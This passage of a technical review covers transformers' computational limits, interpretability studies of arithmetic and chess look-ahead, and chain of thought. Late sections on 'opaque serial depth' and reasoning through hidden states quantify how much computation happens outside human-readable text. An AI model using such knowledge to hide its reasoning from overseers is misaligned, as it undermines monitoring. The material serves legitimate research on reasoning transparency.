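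Width was a poor substitute for depth. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven permutations to the longest sequence they could handle. If this trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about 2^148 to handle 1,024 permutations. The trend rests on only four widths, from 128 to 1,024, but it agrees with Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of n.

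*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) compares architectures on the same task. Single-layer recurrent networks learned it for arbitrarily long sequences because they take one serial step per symbol. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences. So did S4 and Mamba, two state-space models that read text in order but can process it in parallel during training.

Padding the input with blank symbols also lets a transformer do more computation in parallel, because each blank adds a position where the network can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that if the number of blanks can grow as any power of n, fixed-depth transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Their proof uses idealised attention, which gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest. Svete, Merrill and colleagues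 (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, extended the result to ordinary attention, provided the network's settings may depend on input length in a simple way. They found that with enough padding, extra width or precision beyond about log n bits doesn't let the network solve more problems. With constant precision, the class of solvable problems shrinks to AC0.

Padding therefore adds parallel work but no serial steps. A padded transformer can do more if it also repeats some of its layers about log n times. It can then use the path-doubling method from the shortest-path task to find whether a path connects two nodes. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, this takes 38 layers for a graph of 1,024 nodes, but it also takes a blank symbol for every combination of three nodes, or about a billion symbols. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) reports that depth also helps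 with a method that explores one route at a time and backtracks, because the distance a transformer can look ahead grows exponentially with its number of layers.

Some problems probably need more than a few extra rounds. One example is finding contradictions in sets of if-then rules. Even with a number of repetitions that grows as a power of log n, a padded transformer could do this for every set only if all problems in P could be solved that quickly in parallel, which most complexity theorists doubt.

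### What the limit means for the three priors

Composing permutations is easy by the measures behind all three priors. The program takes a few lines, and its running time adds only about ten bits to Kt for 1,024 permutations. Its circuit size grows in proportion to the number of permutations. A learner that follows any of these priors would therefore learn the function easily at any length. But a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compute it at every length unless TC0 = NC1. Like K^t, a forward pass has a time limit, but it limits serial steps rather than total steps.

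The limit also allows functions that all three priors disfavour. A circuit can check whether an input is on a stored list of 1,000 patternless strings in two steps, by comparing the input with every string in parallel and then taking an OR of the results. The program has to contain the list and the circuit needs gates for each string, but the depth stays the same however long the list is.

The theorems don't show which of the functions a transformer can compute it is more likely to learn. For example, returning the first digit, taking a majority vote and checking a memorised list are all in TC0. Davidovich and Ringel also distinguish what a network can express from what it is biased towards. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that the limit on what transformers can compute might help them learn by narrowing the set of possible functions, but they had no evidence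 for this.

The experiments on depth don't reveal a preference either, because a six-layer network that fails on 1,024 permutations may be unable to solve the task with any weights.

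## Shallow heuristics and serial algorithms inside language models

Current language models can add two two-digit numbers in a single forward pass without needing all their layers, so how they add reflects their inductive bias more than their limits. Several groups have examined the internals of language models to find out whether they add with a serial algorithm, in which each step uses the previous step's result, or with shallow heuristics, which are rules that need few serial steps and each cover only some of the inputs.

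### What each prior predicts

Children learn to add numbers column by column. A program for this method needs the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and its length doesn't depend on how long the numbers are. A learner that favours short descriptions should find one such procedure and use it wherever a text requires addition.

The column method of addition takes one step per column, because each column may need a carry from the one before. A learner penalised for depth should instead apply many rules at once and add up their effects on each answer's score. For example, if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, one rule can raise the score of every answer that ends in 5, while another can raise the score of every answer between 90 and 99. Neither rule determines the answer alone, but 95 is the only answer whose score both rules raise.

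A learner that favours small circuits could learn either shallow heuristics or a serial algorithm, depending on how many rules it takes to cover the inputs. A list of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. The column method, written out once for each column, needs about 200, so it makes the smaller circuit. In chess, heuristics could make the smaller circuit. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking three turns ahead means examining 27,000 positions, whereas a few hundred rules about the current position might suggest a good move in most games.

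The column method adds two-digit numbers in only two serial steps, so two-digit addition is a better test of whether a network reuses one procedure than of whether it avoids serial steps.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with no special training in arithmetic: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four basic operations. These models read each whole number up to some limit as a single symbol.

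To find the parts that matter, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on 226 − 68, but replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model then shifted towards the answer to the other problem, the component was important. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLP layers, which process each position separately, work out the answer. In Llama3-8B, a simple classifier could read the answer at the last position only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the network.

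About 200 neurons in each of these later layers were enough to produce the right answers. Most of them respond to a recognisable pattern. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

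They tested the idea by switching neurons off. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. They could also use the numbers in a prompt to predict which neurons the model would need to answer it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing other important neurons at random reduced it much less.

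Pythia-6.9B showed no late switch to a general rule like the one seen in grokking. Its final set of heuristics built up gradually, and the neurons in that set already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at earlier stages. However, the earliest version analysed had completed 23,000 of 143,000 training steps and was already good at arithmetic, so an earlier switch would have gone unnoticed.

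These results are moderate evidence against a single compact procedure. They would be stronger evidence if the models read numbers one digit at a time. A model that reads 226 as one symbol has to learn separately which digits each number contains before it can add by columns, which removes much of column addition's advantage in description length. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

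### One sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Because a single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a substitute for the MLP layers made of up to 30 million simpler units, called features. A penalty during training kept most features inactive at any one time. The researchers then held the attention pattern fixed and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

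"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path uses approximate sizes to get from "about 36" and "about 60" to "the sum is near 92". Another uses last digits to get from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". Later layers combine the two results to produce 95.

To check this, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features in the model itself. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. The exact answers fit this account less well. An answer of 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 and 9, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

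The method is deeper than a simple vote, because a unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't recognise a sum in one step. Suppose a unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers and give the unit the same combined input, so it must also be active for at least one of them, although neither adds up to 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, and in Haiku the features that provide it work like entries in a one-digit addition table.

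Haiku also reuses these entries. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the feature for 6 + 9 is active when the model continues a table of astronomical times, fills in a column of costs, or gives the publication year of a journal's 36th volume. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result, for example when calculating (4 + 5) × 3.

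Sharing one table entry among such different texts would benefit a learner that favours short descriptions or small circuits, but not one penalised only for depth. The reuse is therefore moderate evidence for one of those two preferences, but it doesn't show which.

### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as Nikankin and colleagues had, along with Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number a largely through nine quantities:

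a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The models represent each number as a position on a line and an angle on each of four circles, which together form a kind of helix. They add by combining the angles, much as the small transformer in the grokking experiments does for modular addition. For example, on the circle with period T = 10, 36 is at 6/10 of a turn and 59 is at 9/10. The total is 15/10 of a turn, which ends at 5/10, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with period T = 100, the two angles add up to 95/100 of a turn.

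Attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

To test the helix by patching, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted a reconstruction of the right number built from the nine quantities, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own full representation of the right number. A standard nine-number summary that assumes no circles raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09.

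### How much each account explains

The three accounts report their success in different ways:

| Source | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Performance that remains when averages replace everything outside the important components | 96% |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Important neurons that match a rule on their list | 91% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Effect of the nine quantities compared with the full representation | 86% |
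| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Prompts GPT-J still completes with 1% of its neurons | 80% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Performance with fitted waves in place of those neurons' real inputs | about 75% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Difficult predictions that the substitute for an 18-layer model gets the same | 50% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts of all kinds for which tracing gives a satisfying insight | about 25% |

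The 96% figure concerns where the calculation takes place, not how it works. The 91% figure depends on a generous standard, which counts a neuron as matching a rule if the prompts that most activate the neuron overlap by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covers. The helix does well for addition and subtraction, but does worse than the standard summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. Lindsey and colleagues say their published examples are a biased sample because they chose cases where their tools worked.

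### Many rules or one rule in many parts

Nikankin and colleagues described addition in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B as a bag of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark described it as an algorithm. Both descriptions may be correct for the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 as one heuristic. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, that neuron responds to one position on the circle with period T = 10. Neurons for the other nine last digits would follow the same formula with a different angle, so all ten heuristics would be instances of one rule.

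The methods encourage these different conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues compiled their list of rules by looking at what individual neurons respond to, and they warn that this imposes human categories on the model. Ameisen and colleagues used a penalty that favours features that respond to only a few inputs, but they say such features are not guaranteed to be the most economical way to divide up the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose waves and a straight line before they fitted anything.

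The parallel paths are unlikely to be just a product of the tools. Interventions on the original model changed the last digit while leaving the rough size mostly intact, so the model must handle the two at least partly separately. The helix account also has parallel parts, since each circle handles its own remainder. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the same method, although some features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, can't be described well as waves.

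The number of rules matters for description length, but it is much less certain. If one formula generates a thousand neurons, a program can describe them briefly. But the formula in the helix account has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, and Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 4,587 neurons, which makes about 124,000 numbers. Nobody has shown that a much shorter description would reproduce what those neurons do.

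The models' mistakes are further evidence against a strong preference for short programs. GPT-J gets 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right and Llama3.1-8B gets 98%. Exact addition has a very short program, but reproducing GPT-J's 1,950 irregular errors as well takes a longer one. A learner that reliably found the shortest program consistent with correct arithmetic would not make those errors. However, these models may not have trained enough on arithmetic, so their mistakes could reflect a failure to find the short program rather than a different preference.

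### Looking ahead in chess

Board games offer tasks with more serial steps. Nikankin and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained to predict legal Othello moves also relied on many heuristics. But this task may require only heuristics, because whether a move is legal depends just on the current board.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a separate search program, but the researchers used the network alone. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a position in a text. With one forward pass per move, it plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

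The researchers tested for look-ahead on puzzles where it seemed most likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. Each has a single best line of play, with a move, a reply and a third move. If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they changed each position slightly so that the best move was different, then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, doing this on the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the right answer by as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most important other square had less than a third of this effect on the log odds. The altered square mattered most in early layers, the destination of the third move in middle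 layers, and the destination of the first move in late layers.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Blocking this connection had a larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple classifier predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

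Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" during the forward pass, and argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead.

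This is strong evidence against the idea that networks use only shallow heuristics, and against a bias against depth so strong that training never finds serial algorithms. It is weaker evidence about typical behaviour, because the puzzles were selected and Leela learned from the results of an earlier version's search, so its training directly rewarded look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues also don't know the exact algorithm Leela uses.

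Look-ahead by itself is also not evidence that networks favour short programs. Researchers identified 22 attention heads that follow the knight's move, 27 for the bishop's and 29 for the rook's, spread fairly evenly over the network's 15 layers. A program could state each rule once and reuse it. The network seems to keep many copies, which is expected if repeating a step in a later layer takes new weights. The heads may do different jobs, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits a preference for small circuits better than one for short descriptions.

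### Two or three facts in one pass

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model can first find the state and then its capital, or it can rely on a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does both. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make Austin more likely, but a more direct path also contributes. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that the two-step path affects the answer.

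They found other intermediate steps in the same model. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, it activated features for the likely diagnosis, pre-eclampsia, and used them to suggest a further symptom to ask about. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, before writing any of the second, it activated features for possible rhymes. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

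Correct answers alone are weak evidence of two-step reasoning, because the model may have seen the first and last items together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which researchers taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when only one was invented and the other was real.

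This failure is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for short programs. A program that stores each fact once can look it up at any step. An ordinary network may need another copy of the fact in a later layer for the second look-up, which would favour circuit size over description length. But other obstacles could cause the same failure. For example, the first look-up might produce its result in a form that the second can't use.

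Newer models do better with facts learned in training. On questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing any reasoning. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, and the later Opus 4.5 did worse. Few texts are likely to link Tesla directly to the element, so most of these successes probably involve real intermediate steps. The three-step successes rule out a fixed limit of two look-ups per pass, but accuracy falls sharply with the third step, as it would if each further step were hard to learn.

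### How models use their layers

A deeper model could use its extra layers to compose more steps, or it could spread the same steps over more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, with a small set of school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed.

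Skipping a layer in the first half of the network had large effects on later layers. Skipping one in the second half still affected the next word, but had little effect on later layers or on the words after that. The model's prediction, read off after each layer, also began to approach the final prediction around the halfway point. The second half of the network therefore seems mostly to refine the probabilities of the next word rather than produce results for later steps.

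They also tested whether harder problems use deeper layers. Their depth score is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's importance:

d = Σ l × e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later computations for the words that follow. The score did not rise with the number of facts a question combined or with the difficulty of a mathematics problem. In a sum with several terms, all the numbers stayed important until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas a serial method would have finished with the early terms first.

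This finding is compatible with the two-step path from Dallas to Austin, despite the apparent conflict. If an additional look-up moved 5% of the total importance ten layers later, the depth score would rise by only half a layer, which would be hard to detect with 20 examples per level. A short chain of look-ups can also fit into the first half of a deep network. The results are better evidence against long serial calculations than against short ones.

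To compare models of different depths, Csordás and colleagues predicted the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using a separate linear formula for each pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model is more like a stretched version of the smaller one than a model that adds new kinds of computation. This favours refinement over additional steps but doesn't rule out additional steps, because a linear match can miss new computations that take up a small part of the activations.

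A preference for few serial steps would explain these results, but so might the training task. Most text is partly unpredictable, and a model can reduce its errors by using layers to adjust the probabilities of many possible next words. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, the models used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models did not have to predict the questions, which are hard to guess, and strongest in models that reused the same layers.

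On one set of longer problems than those in training, the results were as follows:

| Training | Ordinary transformer | Reused layers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting questions and answers | 41% | 36% |
| Predicting answers only | 48% | 63% |

Reusing layers helped only when the training task let the model focus on the answers. The architecture and the training task both affect how much serial computation a network learns, so language models' limited use of their depth is only weak evidence that neural networks generally favour fast computations.

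### What changes with scale

Larger models still seem to use heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of rules in Llama3-70B as in Llama3-8B, and removing them did similar damage. The arithmetic studies all concern models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 add.

Larger language models appear to reuse components more. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and larger models shared a greater proportion of their circuitry between languages. If networks shared components only because they were short of space, larger ones should share less. The increase is more consistent with a preference for short descriptions or small circuits, although larger models also usually train for longer and on more text.

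## How chain of thought changes the computation available

A language model that writes out its working can repeat a step without storing another copy of that step in a later layer. Each forward pass processes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A sampling program picks one token and adds it to the text. The next pass processes the extended text from the first layer, so early layers can use a result that previously existed only in the last layer.

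To track five cups through 1,024 instructions, the model can write down the arrangement after each one. Each forward pass then only has to find the latest arrangement and apply the next instruction to it. After 1,024 tokens, a 32-layer network has run 32,768 layers in sequence, reusing the same 32 layers of weights for each token.

Chain of thought lets a model repeat a step many times with little increase in description length, because the model needs the weights for that step only once, plus a few more to keep its place and stop. Musat describes chain of thought as another form of looping and cites proofs that it also makes transformers Turing-complete, but his theorem about weight norm covers only networks that loop internally.

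A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas a layer holds thousands of numbers. Later passes can also attend to what the network computed at earlier positions, but each layer reads only from the layer below, so information from the last layer can return to the first only through the written token.

### What a chain of a given length allows

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared chains with Turing machines. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) the problems that some transformer can solve by writing about t tokens. For inputs of length n, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they proved that

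TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where ⊆ means that the second set contains the first. One token is enough for each step of the machine, and a chain of t tokens can't do much more than t² + n² steps of work. They also proved that a machine with memory proportional to t + log n can reproduce the chain's answer.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
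| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L |
| Proportional to n | Every finite automaton, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

To simulate a Turing machine, the network must look up what the machine wrote earlier. This is hard because attention produces averages, so a count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/20 at position 20. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with the reciprocal of its position. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) point in the same direction, and layer normalisation removes the difference in their lengths, so the network can match the two counts. The construction assumes idealised attention and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation, but the upper limits don't depend on either assumption.

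*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why a chain of about log n tokens adds so little. If each token is one bit, a chain of ten tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, in constant depth, and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it. Under the paper's assumptions about rounding, a logarithmic chain therefore doesn't take a transformer beyond the limits of a single forward pass. This method is not feasible for a chain of 1,000 tokens, because it would take 2^1000 parallel checks.

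They also proved that T tokens are enough to compute any circuit of T gates. The network writes one gate's value per token. At each position, a stored label identifies the next gate's type and the two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values and the rest of the layer combines them.

The two constructions have very different description lengths. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, and their position labels contain the whole circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all input lengths, and it contains only the machine's table of rules. A chain of thought therefore gives a long computation a short description only if the computation repeats the same few steps.

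Chain of thought does not make slow programs practical. Program A, the invented example with 100 bits of code and a trillion steps, could need a trillion tokens, which would take about 317 years at 100 tokens per second.

Li and colleagues tested whether chains help because they add serial steps or only because they give the network more training information. They trained small transformers on answers alone, on chains that the network could read back, or on the same intermediate results as targets that it could not read back. For permutations of five objects, networks without a chain mostly did no better than guessing, while those with one did well even with few layers. On the other two tasks that seem to require serial work, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit, reading back the intermediate results also worked better than having them only as targets. Extra training information therefore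 can't explain the whole benefit. However, to save computing time, the researchers scored each token with the correct chain before it rather than running the networks on their own output.

### How many tokens a problem needs

These results show that a sufficiently long chain is enough, but not how short it can be. The number of operations in a forward pass sets one general limit. A pass over n tokens takes about n² operations, so if every algorithm for a problem takes at least n³ steps, a chain needs at least about n tokens. Otherwise, running the transformer would be a faster algorithm. This argument gives few useful limits because complexity theorists can rarely prove that a problem has no fast algorithm.

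Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) began a systematic study of such limits in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. They derived bounds, tight up to logarithmic factors, for idealised transformers whose attention picks out particular positions. They point out that transformers seem to need chains in practice even for problems in TC0, such as parity and multiplication.

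Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, instead limit how much information a model can bring together for one token. They cut the text at an arbitrary point. Only a summary of a bits and b individually chosen tokens can cross from the part before the cut, and a and b stay fixed however long the text is. With these limits, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input for three problems:

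- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros
- finding two numbers in a list that add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number
- finding whether a path connects two nodes

The proof uses pairs of inputs that have different right answers but get the same output from the model. If the summary has ten bits, at least two of any 1,025 different beginnings share a summary. Tomlinson and colleagues construct beginnings that also contain identical decoy tokens, which take up all the attention, so the model writes the same next token for both. Each further token of reasoning requires more decoys, and inputs to the three problems can contain enough of them that any chain shorter than some fixed fraction of the input length fails.

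These limits apply to a simplified model of communication and do not hold for every transformer. For example, a transformer can find which digit is more common in one pass by averaging over the whole string. Parity is also easy in the simplified model, although real transformers have great difficulty with it.

Experiments give the account some support. When GPT-5.2 solved the three problems, its number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input size, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. Performance fell substantially when the researchers allowed too few reasoning tokens, which suggests that the models needed many of them and that the growth was not merely a habit of going through the input item by item.

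### Filler tokens, loops and hidden states

Filler tokens are text without useful content, such as a row of dots or a repetition of the question. Like padding with blank symbols, they add parallel work but no serial steps. The text is known in advance, so no position has to wait for the result of the one before.

A looped network does the opposite, adding serial steps without adding text or weights. A third approach, which Meta researchers used in a method called COCONUT, feeds the last layer's list of numbers back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. For a 32-layer network, the methods compare as follows:

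| What the network does before it answers | Layers in sequence | Longest run without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 32 |
| Reads 1,000 filler tokens | 32 | 32 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | about 32,000 | 32 |
| Runs all its layers ten times | 320 | 320 |
| Feeds back 1,000 lists of numbers | about 32,000 | about 32,000 |

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics tests with filler tokens than when they answered directly. Those models are now old, and the paper warns against extrapolating from them to larger ones. A newer model might use filler tokens for parallel computation, which can help with some problems, without gaining any serial depth.

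Methods that reason without text have come close to the accuracy of written reasoning on some tests. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), a model reached 97% of the accuracy of an explicit chain of thought while answering 3.9 times as fast. The best earlier methods reached 94% at twice the speed or 91% at 3.9 times the speed. The paper compares methods using models of up to 3 billion weights on school mathematics, which takes few steps, so the results provide little evidence about problems that need thousands of tokens.

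### Accuracy without the written chain

If a chain supplies serial steps that one pass lacks, removing its content should reduce accuracy on tasks that need those steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth threshold circuit of feasible size can reach. Suppose a simple procedure that ignores the model's chain replaces it with dots or a copy of the question. The replacement and the final pass together form a constant-depth circuit, so the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

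A related theorem limits how closely a constant-depth method can match a model's chains by writing them in one go. If the model is right 95% of the time with its chain, and constant-depth computation can be right at most 20% of the time, then the method's distribution of chains must differ from the model's by at least 0.75, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The useful tokens must build on one another over many rounds, but a single pass must be able to read the answer from the finished chain, because that is how the model produces its answer.

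He and colleagues tested this on products of even permutations of five objects, of which there are 60. They take random guessing, or 1 in 60, as the ceiling for this task without a chain. This depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1, since otherwise constant-depth circuits could solve the task. Small four-layer transformers trained with a chain solved the task at every length from 8 to 128, but fell to guessing when the researchers erased the chain. Without a chain, deeper networks handled longer inputs before failing. Among networks trained to write chains of different lengths, only those that wrote one step per permutation solved the task.

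On MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought reduced the accuracy of open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. The models had 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. When the researchers kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

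Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on these mathematics problems without its chain, so the drop doesn't show how many of them require serial work. A model trained to reason before it answers may also be bad at answering immediately, even when one pass would be enough. The theorem limits the accuracy a model can keep without its chain, but it doesn't guarantee that the model reaches that limit.

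Models rely less on the chain of thought for easier problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that in French, Chinese and some other languages, accuracy on school mathematics was about 20% before the model wrote any reasoning. It found little sign of reasoning without a written chain on a multilingual version of AIME. The paper interprets the chain mainly as a way to bring out an answer the model has already computed. That may be right for some easy questions, but the model got about 80% of the school problems wrong when it answered without written reasoning.

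### Depth between readable steps

The number of layers is a crude measure of serial computation, since a layer can contain several operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuit depth instead. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation between two steps that people can read. Each gate handles at most two numbers, so adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. They also limit circuits to a feasible size, which excludes giant lookup tables. Finding the smallest possible depth is impractical, so they calculate an upper limit from the network's design.

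For Google's Gemma 3 models, each processing the longest text it can, the limits range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. The largest model's limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

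depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values each position holds, and S is the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. A network with 80 layers, 8,192 values per position and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the values per position adds 320, whereas doubling the layers doubles the depth. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning within that text leaves the depth at 6,880, because each token ends one opaque stretch of computation and begins another. Feeding 1,000 hidden states back into the network instead of writing tokens would raise the depth to nearly 7 million.

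Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that writes out a chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly added serial computation by letting models write more. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

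The measured depth can depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma writes many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives its depth as 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret what passes between rounds, but 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues try to reduce such disagreements by looking at how the model learned its tokens. They count a token as a readable step if it got its meaning from pretraining, the initial training on human text, and later changes haven't turned it into a code for some other kind of data. Reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts, so the measure reflects a model's design more than the legibility of its text.

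Depth also measures the sequential computation available to a model, which may be more than it uses. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition, which counts a long sequence of operations even when those operations compute very little. Language models seem to use much of their depth to refine their prediction of the next word.

### A price per token

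Within one forward pass, every setting of the weights takes the same time, so a charge for time has nothing to act on. Chains vary in length, which gives training something to charge for. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. With a length penalty, the reward for a chain of T tokens might be

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − c × T

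where c is the price of a token. This charge is linear, whereas Kt charges for the logarithm of time. Going from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens adds log₂ 64 = 6 bits to Kt. At a price of 0.001 per token, it costs 63 units of reward.

A penalty of one thousandth per token would be far too high in this formula. A right answer earns 1, so the penalty for any chain longer than 1,000 tokens would exceed the reward, and the model would do better to guess. With a penalty of one millionth per token, the extra 63,000 tokens lower the score by 0.063, so they are worth writing if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 6.3 percentage points.

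Units of reward aren't bits, but one can convert them when training also penalises departures from the pretrained model. If β is the strength of that second penalty, in its standard form, the best distribution over chains is

P(chain) ∝ P₀(chain) × e^(reward/β)

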